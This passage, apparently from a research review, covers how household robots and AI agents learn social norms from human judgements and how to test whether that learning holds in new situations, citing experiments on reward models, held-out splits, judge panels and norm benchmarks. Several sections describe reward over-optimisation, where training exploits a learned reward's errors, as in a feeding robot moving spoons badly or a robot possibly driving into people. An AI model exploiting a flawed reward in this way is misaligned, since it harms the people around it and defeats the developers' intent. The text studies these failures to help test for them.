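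The proof treats the quality of each reply as an independent random draw, so a judgement about one reply gives no information about a similar one. In real manners, similar replies tend to be similarly appropriate, so a survey might support a larger change than the formula allows. Still, the square-root-of-a-logarithm shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with real language models. In those experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons in place of people.

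### Larger reward models

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models made fewer mistakes that training could exploit. The models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones led to higher gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That threshold probably depends on the task, since Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 comparisons to teach simulated robots one clear goal, whereas Gao's language models had to follow many kinds of instructions.

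Making the agent larger did not make over-optimisation worse. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, and the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance from their original policies.

Tien and colleagues got less encouraging results with larger reward models. Only the feeding robot improved steadily, and only with the largest dataset. In one comparison, the larger network matched the true reward better on states in the training data, but worse on states the robot reached after training. It had enough capacity to fit the recordings more closely, including their peculiarities.

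On RMGAP, a language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four replies at once got 69.8% of pairs right, compared with 66.8% for the best method using a model with 7 billion. The larger model gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request only 16% of the time. These were general language models prompted to act as judges, so the result is weak evidence of how a reward model of that size would behave after training on people's judgements.

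Training on preferences can also improve more than the style of replies. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models on human feedback before training them on mathematics and programming. They report that the first stage made replies less wordy and improved reasoning well beyond what they would expect from matching preferences. The researchers would have noticed a decline because a program can check answers in mathematics and programming, but developers have no such check for a robot's manners.

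### From spoons and summaries to manners

None of these experiments measured appropriateness. In most of them, programs or other models supplied the judgements, so researchers could measure the gap between the learned reward and the true one. Appropriateness has no true reward to compare against, only more judgements from people who partly disagree. The percentages therefore don't carry over to a household robot, though it might fail in the same ways.

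A mistake like the one with the spoon could plausibly happen in a social setting. A reward model could learn that "closer is better" from the conversation ratings in *Mind Your Manners!*, which rose as the robot came closer. If the robot can choose its own position and no picture shows it bumping into anyone, training might teach it to drive into people before it speaks. Nobody seems to have tested this by training a robot on those ratings.

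The more actions a robot can choose from, the more exposed it is to over-optimisation. The companion robot in the survey by Xu and colleagues had only 18 behaviours. Researchers can ask about all of them, so no action is rare in the data and there are few errors for training to exploit. This protection weakens when the robot acts many times in a row, because people can't judge every sequence. It largely disappears if the robot also composes what it says. The survey may have established that the robot should speak after the call, but training can search through every sentence it could say about the parcel, and respondents will have judged almost none of them.

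## How can one test whether learned social behaviour holds up in new situations?

A held-out test did not show that the feeding robot would carry spoons behind people's heads, because the test examples were much like the training data. Tests closer to real use cost more, so it makes sense to start with the existing survey answers, then examine what the trained agent does, and then pay new people to judge it.

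### Holding back part of the survey

The easiest test is to leave some survey answers out of training and see whether the reward model predicts them. What the result means depends on which answers the researchers leave out.

If a developer holds out a random fifth of the survey answers for testing, a model could score well by remembering the average rating of each action in each scene. In *Mind Your Manners!*, about 15 people rated each scene, so a typical held-out rating would have about a dozen training ratings of the same action in the same scene. Holding out whole scenes prevents this but can leave near-duplicates in the training data. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenarios for robots in *NormAct*, making 50 variants of each of eleven tasks, such as crossing a road or returning a shared object. The variants differ in where people and objects are, in the viewpoint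 and in background detail. If a developer trained on a random 80% of such a collection, each test scenario would have about 40 variants of the same task in the training data.

| Held out | What good predictions show |
|---|---|
| Random answers | The model can fill gaps in a survey it has mostly seen |
| All answers from some respondents | It can predict other people's views of familiar situations |
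| Whole scenarios | It can handle new versions of familiar situations, such as a call in another room |
| Whole kinds of situation | It can handle phone calls, say, after learning only from meals, visits and naps |

A developer who expects an agent to meet both new owners and new kinds of situation should leave some respondents and some kinds of situation out of training entirely, then test the agent only on those respondents' judgements of those kinds of situation.

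A test can easily fall between two rows of this table, as the one in *LUDIUS* does. *LUDIUS* reports that after an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was trained on social situations, its success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 26.8% to 52.9%. Most of the improvement came from carrying out decisions more reliably. None of the test episodes were in the training data, but some of the training episodes came from the same generator as the test. The result is therefore better evidence of how the model handles new episodes of a familiar kind than of how it handles unfamiliar kinds.

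Developers can also make a good split unreliable by testing on it too often. Suppose they train 20 versions of an agent, each of which would act acceptably 80% of the time, and test them all on the same 40 scenarios. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 91% by luck. The developers should therefore keep one set of scenarios unused until they have chosen a version.

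### Comparing rewards and comparing behaviour

Even the strictest split tests only whether the reward model predicts people's answers. In simulation, a program with a known reward plays the user, so researchers can also check how close the learned reward is to the true one, or how much true reward the robot's behaviour earns.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show that both measures can mislead. They consider a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $R = w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ describes a path and $w$ is the user's weights. To compare learned weights $w'$ with the true ones, researchers often use the cosine of the angle between them:

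$$\alpha = \frac{w' \cdot w}{\lVert w' \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

Identical directions give 1. To measure behaviour instead, researchers use the regret of the path the robot picks, measured in true reward.

In one example, a robot drives to a goal, and the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. Of two estimates of the user's preferences, one puts slightly too much weight on smoothness and the other slightly too much on length.

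| Learned weights (length, smoothness) | Similarity to true weights | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

*Two estimates of a user whose true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, from Wilde and Alonso-Mora.*

The two estimates score equally well on the similarity measure, although the user's cost on the way to the first goal is more than six times as high with one as with the other. Someone who tested only with the first goal would choose the estimate in the top row, which does worse with the second goal.

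Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the regret has no upper limit even when the similarity is arbitrarily close to 1, but not exactly 1. For example, suppose the owner minds a minute of delay and a minute of interruption equally, with weights of 0.5 each, and the robot has learned weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The similarity is 0.9998. If the robot can save 100 minutes of delay by causing 102 minutes of interruption, it will do so, because this gains about one point by the learned weights (51 − 49.98). By the owner's weights, it loses one point (50 − 51). If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the loss would be a thousand times larger too.

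That worst case needs features that can grow without limit. Let $\phi^*$ describe the best path and $\phi'$ the one the robot chose. The robot chose it because it scored at least as high under $w'$, so $w' \cdot (\phi^* - \phi') \le 0$, and subtracting this from the regret gives

$$w \cdot (\phi^* - \phi') \;\le\; (w - w') \cdot (\phi^* - \phi') \;\le\; \lVert w - w' \rVert\,\lVert \phi^* - \phi' \rVert$$

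If twelve yes-or-no features describe each action, the last factor is at most $\sqrt{12}$, about 3.5. Weights within 0.1 of the truth then make a single choice at most 0.35 worse. So accurate weights protect the user when the features are bounded, but developers have to work out the limit for their own features, because a high similarity alone doesn't determine it.

The other proof shows that a robot can earn nearly all the available reward in training and almost none in some test situation. In the simple phone-and-door example, a reward model with a negative weight on the phone can have zero regret in closed-door calls and still make the robot interrupt when the door is open.

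To see how common such problems are, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random weights for three simulated tasks and used them both as users' preferences and as estimates of those preferences. The reward an estimate earned in one situation correlated with the reward it earned in another at an average of 0.44 for a navigating robot, 0.48 for a driving robot and 0.80 for an arm that serves drinks, though the arm's worst case was −0.21. Because the estimates were random rather than learned from data, the correlations don't show how well a real learning algorithm would transfer. They are still some reason to test in several situations, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora propose looking for the ones where the robot does worst.

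None of this is possible with real users, because nobody knows their true weights. Researchers instead have to predict people's choices or show people what the robot does.

### Showing the robot's actions to new people

In *Deep Q-network for social robotics using emotional social signals*, Belo, Azevedo and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated Pepper robot to choose whether to wait, look, wave or offer its hand when greeting people. The robot used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action, which learned from 15,000 simulated episodes. A program determined how the simulated person reacted, and the researchers set the rewards, so the training did not use a survey.

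They then collected 100 scenarios, each with the person's emotion, the robot's action and a one-second film of what the robot saw. Thirteen volunteers said whether the action was acceptable and, if not, which of the robot's other actions would have been best. The researchers treated the most common answer as the correct action.

The reported accuracy of 89.5% is an average of four separate accuracies, one for each action. If the robot waves and the panel prefers looking, that counts as a mistake for waving and for looking, but as correct for waiting and for shaking hands. The published figures imply that the robot's action matched the panel's in 79 of the 100 scenarios. This averaging raises the scores of weak agents more. A robot that acted at random scored 62% on the same measure, although it matched the panel in only 24 scenarios.

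Most of the disagreement was about waving and looking. The robot waved in 27 scenarios, and the panel agreed in 16. For example, the robot waved at people who were far away or had their backs turned, which the panel found hard to accept. The panel agreed every time the robot looked at someone, but also wanted it to look in 12 cases where it did something else.

The volunteers saw the robot's action before they answered, so someone who found looking and waiting equally good would have accepted either. This is a reasonable way to measure whether people accept what a robot does, especially since Xu and colleagues' respondents agreed much more about which behaviour was acceptable than about which was best. It is a less fair way to compare robots, because Belo and colleagues used the same answers to score a version trained without information about emotions. That version matched the panel 45 times,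 but it was marked wrong if it waited where the panel had accepted looking, even if the panel would have accepted waiting too. The emotional information probably helped, but by less than the gap between 79 and 45 suggests.

When an agent picks from a short list of actions, judges can rate every action before learning which one it chose. A conversation or two minutes of movement has no such list, so judges have to watch what the agent does. Researchers can still hide which agent it is and mix in recordings of the untrained agent. Judges should also know only what the agent could have known when it acted. For example, if they see a courier drive off after a robot has made its decision, they will rate the outcome as well as the decision.

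The choice of judges also matters. Ziegler and colleagues warned that good ratings from the people who supplied the training data show only that the agent fits those people. A new panel should be made up of people who will live with the robot, including those it might disturb. For example, the panel for the family that thinks it is fine to interrupt the au pair's calls should include the au pair.

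A panel of 13 people is large enough to judge clear cases but not close ones. If 80% of the population finds an action acceptable, a majority of a random panel of 13 will reject it less than 1% of the time. If 60% find it acceptable, a majority will reject it 23% of the time. Researchers should therefore report how the panel split, not just the majority view.

### Changing one fact

An agent can also get good marks from a panel by doing the same thing in every situation. If waiting is right in 80% of the test scenarios, a robot that always waits scores 80%.

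Researchers can test whether learned social behaviour holds up by using pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, and counting a pair as passed only if the robot acts acceptably in both. For example, a courier can leave a parcel on the doorstep in one version but needs a signature in the other. A robot that always waits fails every pair in which the right action changes, and one that chooses at random between two actions passes about a quarter of them. Changing facts that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the wallpaper, is also useful. A panel should decide which changes matter, because developers may overlook the same things they overlooked when they wrote the survey.

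*LUDIUS* used this approach to check one of its own tests, in which a simulated robot helps a family celebrate Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and receives the household's rules in writing. The researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example. They tried seven models on each episode, giving 77 combinations. The models had passed 57 of these with the original rules, and they passed 56 of those 57 with the reversed ones. So in these episodes they followed the written rules rather than the usual custom.

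Following a written rule is easier than applying one learned from a survey. The researchers also caution that changing one family's rules doesn't show that the models would cope with other households or cultures. An agent trained on survey answers has no written rule to reverse, but developers could train a second copy with the answers about one norm reversed. If both copies behave the same way in a new situation, that behaviour comes from something other than those answers, probably earlier training.

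### Norms that nobody mentions

People usually don't remind a robot of the relevant social rule, so Zhao and colleagues gave three language models ordinary goals in simulated scenes where the robot could reach the goal politely or rudely. The models saw the scene, produced a sequence of actions, and were scored only on those actions. Each model tried every scenario with no cue, with a general cue such as a mention of traffic rules, and with the specific rule.

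With no cue, the three models tested (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. The general cue raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%. In the task of washing used dishes, the models never complied without a cue and complied 42.7% of the time when told the rule. Newer models may do better.

Comparing the three conditions helps to show why an agent fails. If it behaves well only when someone states the rule, it can carry out the polite action but doesn't recognise when to do so. If it fails even when told the rule, it may have misread the scene, planned badly or put its goal ahead of the rule. The researchers tested three more kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro.

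| What the model was told | Goal reached | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about norms | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| A general category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |
| The relevant facts in the scene, but no rule | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A cue written by a small model trained to spot relevant norms | 74.2% | 50.2% |

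*Results for Gemini 3 Pro in 550 scenarios, from Zhao and colleagues.*

Describing the relevant facts helped almost as much as stating the rule itself, while general norms from a database hardly helped. Gemini had apparently learned most of the norms but failed to detect that they applied to the scene. But the description may also have worked as a hint, because a person had already selected the relevant facts. The small model generated its cues without anyone selecting facts for it, and they raised compliance to about half even though a third of them missed the relevant norm.

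The researchers chose what counted as compliance, so these scores measure agreement with their norms. Before using such a test for a particular household, developers would need to ask the residents whether they share those norms. Some residents might prefer a robot that leaves the dishes alone unless asked.

### Unfamiliar norms in unfamiliar rooms

A language model that behaves well in a new kitchen may simply have read about how to behave in kitchens. To rule this out, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag or leaving only by certain doors. The test shows whether an agent can learn a norm in one place and follow it in another. It can't show whether people would find the agent's conduct appropriate, because the norms come from penalties that the researchers designed, not from a survey.

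One test places the agent in a simulated café, shop or similar place, drawn as a grid, with five to nine scripted characters. The agent has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The place has a hidden norm, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. Learning stops after 200 steps. The agent then gets new tasks in the same layout and in a different one, each designed so that the shortest route breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it finishes the task without breaking the norm.

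| Agent | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Deep Q-network with image input | 12.7% | 2.0% |

*How often agents finished the task without breaking the norm, from Li and colleagues.*

The language models lost little in the new layout, but each had written its belief about the norm as a sentence, which the researchers then froze. A sentence such as "leave by the left door" applies in any building with a left door. The deep Q-network stored what it had learned in its weights, after a million steps of practice on each norm, and lost most of its modest success in the new layout. It is therefore the closer parallel to a robot whose policy comes from training on a reward model, although it learned from penalties and started from scratch.

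Li and colleagues also held out whole norms. They trained a small language model, with four billion parameters, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same families as the training norms. The best training method raised its success rate from zero to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes. The model improved on the training exercises, so a test on familiar norms would have made the training look much more successful.

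People did better, with a success rate of 88% in both layouts. But this figure counts only the best attempt at each norm, out of an average of four by different people, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

### Asking a model what it would do

A language model that gives a sensible answer about whether a robot should interrupt a work call won't necessarily behave sensibly, though asking it would be much easier than testing its behaviour.

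Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in particular cases. They asked each model 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, then gave it specific scenarios with two options. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices followed it. If a model endorses a principle in nine wordings out of ten and follows it in half the scenarios, the difference is 0.4. The difference averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to most of the general questions.

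In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid for what they contribute. It attributed a less productive colleague's demand for equal bonuses to self-interest. But when "you" were the less productive employee in the scenario, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

Other cases are less clearly inconsistent. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then refused to steer a car into two people to save five. Someone could hold both views, because the general question was about sacrificing only one person.

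The size of the gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then inferred a second ranking from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" in the pairwise comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the researchers dropped those answers and kept only the firmer preferences. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

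Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to its ranking, and often moved them further away. So asking a robot's language model for its principles and then telling it to follow them may not help much either.

In both studies the "choices" were written answers to questions. The robot benchmarks come closer to comparing what a model says with what it does. Zhao and colleagues found that models broke the norm in over a third of trials even when the rule was in their instructions. In one set of *LUDIUS* episodes, GPT-4o attempted an appropriate response in 61% of episodes but passed only 27%, partly because it often wrote a suitable reply without issuing the command to say it aloud, so the residents heard nothing. In the same episodes, GPT-6 Astra attempted an appropriate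 response in 93% and passed 92%. But in episodes where several people wanted different things, it attempted one in 90% and passed 77%.

A developer should therefore score what the robot does and use its explanations only as clues to why it did it.

### How many situations are enough

Suppose a panel finds the robot's action acceptable in 32 of 40 new scenarios. The observed rate $\hat p$ is 80%, but another 40 scenarios would have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

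$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$, the value for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 65% to 90%, so the robot might act unacceptably anywhere from one time in ten to one time in three. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 scenarios.

Serious errors need a different calculation, because a good robot may make none during the test. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

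$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 trials without a serious error, an error rate as high as about 3% is still plausible. At that rate, a robot that makes 50 decisions a day would make more than one serious error a day on average. Lowering the upper limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a serious error.

Both calculations assume independent trials, and running the same scenario 100 times doesn't provide them. Nor do 50 variants of one task. If variants come in groups of $m$ and the intraclass correlation within a group is $\rho$, then $n$ scenarios are worth only about

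$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 550 scenarios in NormAct would be worth about 22. The true correlation may be lower, but compliance without a cue was zero in two whole tasks, which suggests that variants of a task tend to succeed or fail together.

The results also apply only to the population of situations from which the researchers drew the scenarios. Forty scenarios from weekday afternoons in living rooms can't be used to calculate a confidence interval for a bedroom at night, however many judges rate them. Scenarios that testers chose because they expected the robot to fail are useful for finding faults, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

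Comparing two agents takes fewer scenarios if both face the same ones. Suppose the panel accepts one agent's action and rejects the other's in 12 of the 40 scenarios, and the trained agent's action is the accepted one in 10 of those 12. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

### A test that a small team could run

A team with a simulator and a modest budget for judges could proceed as follows.

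1. Describe the homes where the robot will work and list the kinds of situation it will meet there. Before training, set aside two whole kinds and a fifth of the respondents.
2. Fit the reward model and compare its accuracy on random answers, new respondents, new scenarios and the two missing kinds. Compare it each time with a simple rule that gives every action its average rating regardless of the situation.
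3. Ask 40 households that took no part in the survey to note moments in a week when a robot might have acted. Pick one moment at random from each household.
4. Freeze the trained agent and record a minute of its behaviour in each of the 40 scenarios. Do the same with the agent as it was before training on the survey.
5. Recruit 15 new judges, including people whom the robot might disturb. Show them the 80 recordings in random order, over two sessions, without telling them which agent they are watching. Decide in advance how many of the 15 must accept an action for it to count as acceptable.
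6. Make 20 pairs by changing one fact in half of the scenarios. In ten pairs, choose a fact that the judges think should change the action, and in the other ten, one that they think should not.
7. List the serious errors in advance, such as grabbing someone or reading out a private message. Have a program look for them in 300 other simulated situations, drawn independently from the kinds on the list. If it finds none, the rate in such situations is probably below 1%.
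8. Report the results with their intervals and show them separately for each kind of situation. After fixing a fault, test again with new scenarios, because the old ones have now influenced the design.

The pattern of results can suggest the cause of a problem. If accuracy falls sharply on the missing kinds, the survey probably left out something that matters there. If the reward model predicts the judges' views well but the judges dislike the recordings, the policy has probably found actions that the model overrates. If the judges accept most of the recordings but the robot fails the pairs, it is probably relying on a habit that happens to suit most of the 40 homes.

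## Which ways of collecting and using judgements help in new situations?

If a robot interrupts calls because the door is open, more survey answers about closed doors won't fix the problem. Its developers could add an open-door case, ask respondents for their reasons, let the robot keep learning from its owner, or have it hold back when a situation looks unfamiliar. These remedies supply different information, so developers need to know what is missing before choosing one.

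Five studies from 2024 to 2026 tested ways for agents to learn from more than rankings. None of the studies included human judgements of what the agent did after training.

| What the method learns from | Problem it addresses | Cost to people | What they scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason with the ratings | People disagree about a scene | A written reason for each scene | Predicted ratings |
| A conversation about reasons | People mean different things by "respectful" | 16 to 18 minutes each | Predicted judgements |
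| Corrections that name a reason | The agent doesn't know which facts matter | Someone has to watch the agent | Behaviour, counted by a program |
| Choices and how long they took | The user is new | 4 to 16 choices | Predicted choices |
| Button presses and the user's own actions | The user is new and busy | Little beyond the shared task | Estimated preferences and simulated behaviour |

*What five methods learn from and how researchers tested them.*

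### Choosing the next case

Adding the right case is probably the cheapest remedy. In the phone-and-door example, respondents may have chosen waiting because of the phone or because of the closed door. Both explanations predict that 80% will choose waiting in every case surveyed so far. Suppose the developer considers them equally likely. One more answer about a new case should then reveal, on average, this much about which is right:

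$$I = H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(p_{\text{phone}}) + H(p_{\text{door}})\big)$$

The two explanations predict that shares $p_{\text{phone}}$ and $p_{\text{door}}$ of respondents will choose waiting, and $\bar p$ is the average of these shares. The function $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures in bits how uncertain a two-way choice is. The formula takes the total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part that would remain even if the developer knew the right explanation, which is there because respondents disagree with each other.

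| Case | Phone explanation | Door explanation | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a call, door closed | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| On a call, door open | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.07 bits |
| Reading, door closed | 50% | 80% | 65% | 0.07 bits |
| Reading, door open | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

*Predicted share of respondents who choose waiting, and what one answer would reveal.*

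So the developer should ask about a call with the door open or about someone reading behind a closed door. If ten people judge the open-door call and eight choose waiting, the odds become about 7 to 1 in favour of the phone explanation over the door explanation. If only five do, the odds become about 9 to 1 in favour of the door explanation. Eight out of ten wouldn't rule out the phone and the door mattering equally, though. In that case 67% should choose waiting, which fits the result almost as well as the phone explanation does.

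A simpler rule is to ask about the case where the prediction is closest to 50%. Here that rule picks the reader with the open door, but both explanations predict an even split in that case, so an answer wouldn't help show which one is right.

Choosing cases by a formula doesn't always beat choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some of their simulated tasks, the agent did worse than when clips were chosen at random. A formula can also compare only the explanations and cases it is given. If the description of a call doesn't record whether the caller is speaking, the formula can't identify a silent video call as a case to ask about.

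### Asking why

If a respondent adds "because she's talking", the reason shows that the phone mattered rather than the door, without the survey needing another case. Asking for reasons can therefore replace some survey cases, if people report their reasons accurately. They may not, since Chen and colleagues found that participants' stated priorities hardly helped to predict which chatbot replies those participants would prefer.

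*GRACE* uses people's explanations only where a classifier predicts that people would disagree. In those cases, a second network adjusts a language model's ratings of the robot's possible actions to take account of a person's explanation. Otherwise, the robot relies on the unadjusted ratings. The explanations came from survey respondents, and a language model sorted them into seven categories, such as whether people were busy, whether the robot was too close and whether the action was dangerous.

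On scenes kept out of training, a network that adjusted GPT-4o's ratings without using explanations reached a correlation of 0.47 with individual respondents' ratings. Adding explanations raised the correlation to 0.57 and cut the typical error from 1.21 points to 1.09 on the five-point scale. But each explanation came from the person whose ratings the network had to predict, and was about the same scene. Someone who writes that the robot is dangerously close to a child has nearly given their rating for vacuuming. The test therefore doesn't show that explanations from one scene help predict ratings in another. StARS also reached 0.57 on this dataset, in a different test, using a person's ratings of other scenes and no explanations.

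In a home, the robot would need a new explanation for every disputed scene, and the person could often just tell it what to do. One advantage of an explanation over an order is that it adjusts the ratings of all nine actions at once.

The robot would also often ask at the wrong time. The best classifiers identified disputed scenes with a balanced accuracy of 64% on MANNERS-DB and 56% on its extension; guessing would give 50% on either. Volunteers who tried the same task did no better than chance. The extension has only about three ratings per scene, so its labels for disputed scenes are unreliable. Even in scenes where respondents agreed, GPT-4o's typical error was 1.28 points, compared with 1.21 across the whole dataset for a simple network trained on scene descriptions.

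### Talking it through

People may not have a reason ready when a researcher asks for one. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model, GPT-3.5, to help participants work out their reasons. Participants watched an agent gather apples in a small grid, where it and three other agents each owned an orchard, and said whether it behaved respectfully. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features of the behaviour they were basing their judgements on, suggested others they might consider, and asked for their response. Afterwards, a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt judged new episodes on that person's behalf.

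The system also chose the examples. It grouped the recorded episodes by similarity and showed one from each group, then picked one more that the language model was most uncertain about. The comparison system chose its examples the same way and left out only the dialogue, so the study tests the effect of the dialogue but not of how the examples were chosen.

With 21 participants and four examples each, balanced accuracy was 68% with the dialogue and 59% without it. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from one person also reached 59%. A network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, no better than guessing. Blair and colleagues attribute this to people meaning different things by respect. One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each.

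The second study had nine participants and used dilemmas about driverless cars, on which people agreed more. The dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65% with six examples. But networks trained on 30 labels from each person did better, at 79% for individual networks and 77% for a shared one.

The dialogue needs few examples but takes longer than labelling. It took 16 minutes on average in the first study and over 18 in the second. Judging by how fast participants labelled the test scenarios, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. The longer dialogue gave better predictions of what people called respectful, but for the driverless cars, plain labels were both faster and more accurate.

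Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, and five of the 21 in the first study revised their idea of respect when the language model suggested alternatives. Part of the improvement may therefore come from participants shifting their judgements towards the features they had just discussed, either because they had thought more carefully or because the language model had influenced them. The new test scenarios came from the same grid and involved the same kind of dilemma, so neither study shows whether someone's idea of respect in an orchard predicts what they would call respectful in a hallway.

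### When reasons carry over

A more direct test would give an agent a reason in one situation and watch what it does in another. The master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) comes close, though its moral judge was a program rather than a person. The agent delivers parcels in a simulated world where people cross narrow bridges and sometimes fall into the water. When the agent neglects a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact behind it, and the agent stores the pair as a rule. The agent learned that a person being in the water is a reason to rescue them, that a person being on a bridge is a reason not to push them, and that rescue comes first if it can't do both.

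The rules specify what to do but not how to do it. Separate neural networks deliver the parcel, carry out rescues and predict which step might push someone off a bridge. This division lets researchers see which part fails when the world changes.

In one test, Dargasz moved the spot where people fall in. The agent rescued 536 of 537 people at the old spot but only 99 of 396 at the new one. The rule still applied, and the agent set off on a rescue, but it tended to head for the old spot. Retraining only the rescue network solved the problem.

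In another test, a person who had always stood on the left bridge stood on the right one instead. The agent pushed someone off the bridge 438 times in 1,000 episodes, although it had no one to rescue. The agent still had the rule against pushing, but its warning network had learned that the left bridge was dangerous and did not detect that a step on the right bridge would push someone. With a retrained warning network, the agent pushed no one but reached its destination in only 586 of 1,000 episodes. Its delivery network kept trying to use the blocked bridge, so Dargasz had to retrain that network as well.

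The household robot could fail in the same way. The rule "don't interrupt, because she's talking" works with the door open because it doesn't mention the door, which is an advantage over a reward model that gives the door some weight. But the rule no longer applies when she is listening silently on a video call. "Because she's on a call" would be a better reason, but only for a robot that can recognise a silent call. Recognition also seemed to be the bottleneck for Gemini 3 Pro in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

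An agent can also apply a reason too rigidly in a new situation. When Dargasz raised the chance of drowning at each step from 10% to 30%, the agent's successful rescues in a staged dilemma fell from 719 to 413 per 1,000 episodes. In both versions, it pushed a bystander into the water about 450 times on its way to the rescue. Dargasz defends the fixed order of duties because it doesn't depend on quirks of a simulator, but concedes that such an agent should be able to consider likely consequences. A robot that learned from a survey to put quiet before information would have a similar problem if one parcel contained urgently needed medicine.

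### Learning from a new owner

Other methods leave the survey as it is and adapt the reward model to the person the robot meets. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a few of a new person's choices to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The network uses these examples to predict the person's next choice without retraining.

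The network can also use the time that each choice took. In the researchers' model of how people decide, evidence for one option or the other builds up at random until it reaches a threshold, and it gets there sooner when the person has a strong preference. The choices themselves still follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Let $z$ be +1 when someone chooses waiting and −1 when they choose speaking, and let $t$ be the time they take. Then

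$$r(s,\text{wait}) - r(s,\text{speak}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

In the model's units, someone with no preference takes 0.25 on average to choose. If eight of ten respondents choose waiting, $z$ averages 0.6. If they take 0.216 on average, the gap is 1.39, or ln 4, which is also the value the choices alone give.

Response times are more useful when all ten respondents choose waiting, because the choices alone then set no upper limit on the gap. If the respondents take half as long as someone with no preference would, the formula gives a gap of 4. The same calculation might show that people mind an interrupted call to a doctor more than a humming robot, even if eight out of ten object to each.

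Sun and colleagues argue that a model can't adapt correctly to unseen preferences from choices alone, but their proof covers only a network with one simplified layer, which can't undo the curve that links rewards to choices. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can recover the difference in reward between options if it has enough choices. In simulations, the larger GPT-2 network had similar trouble adapting. Its accuracy was 92.5% for simulated people like those in training and 69.4% for a different kind. Adding simulated response times raised accuracy for the different kind to 87.5% and lowered it for people like those in training to 90.5%.

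The improvement was smaller with real people. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 42 participants chose between food gambles. Given 16 earlier choices, GPT-2 predicted new people's choices with 63.1% accuracy, and with 70.5% when it was also given response times. With four earlier choices, accuracy was 58.1% without response times and 60.5% with them. GPT-2 was also given each participant's own ratings of the foods, which a robot would not have for a new owner.

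Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study offers some support for using response times, since people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. But the formula doesn't account for time spent reading the question or being distracted, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be hard to collect. The unseen preferences in their work are also those of new people making a familiar kind of choice. The method might show that an owner dislikes interruptions, but if all her earlier choices were about phone calls behind closed doors, it can't show whether the call or the closed door matters to her.

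### Watching what the owner does

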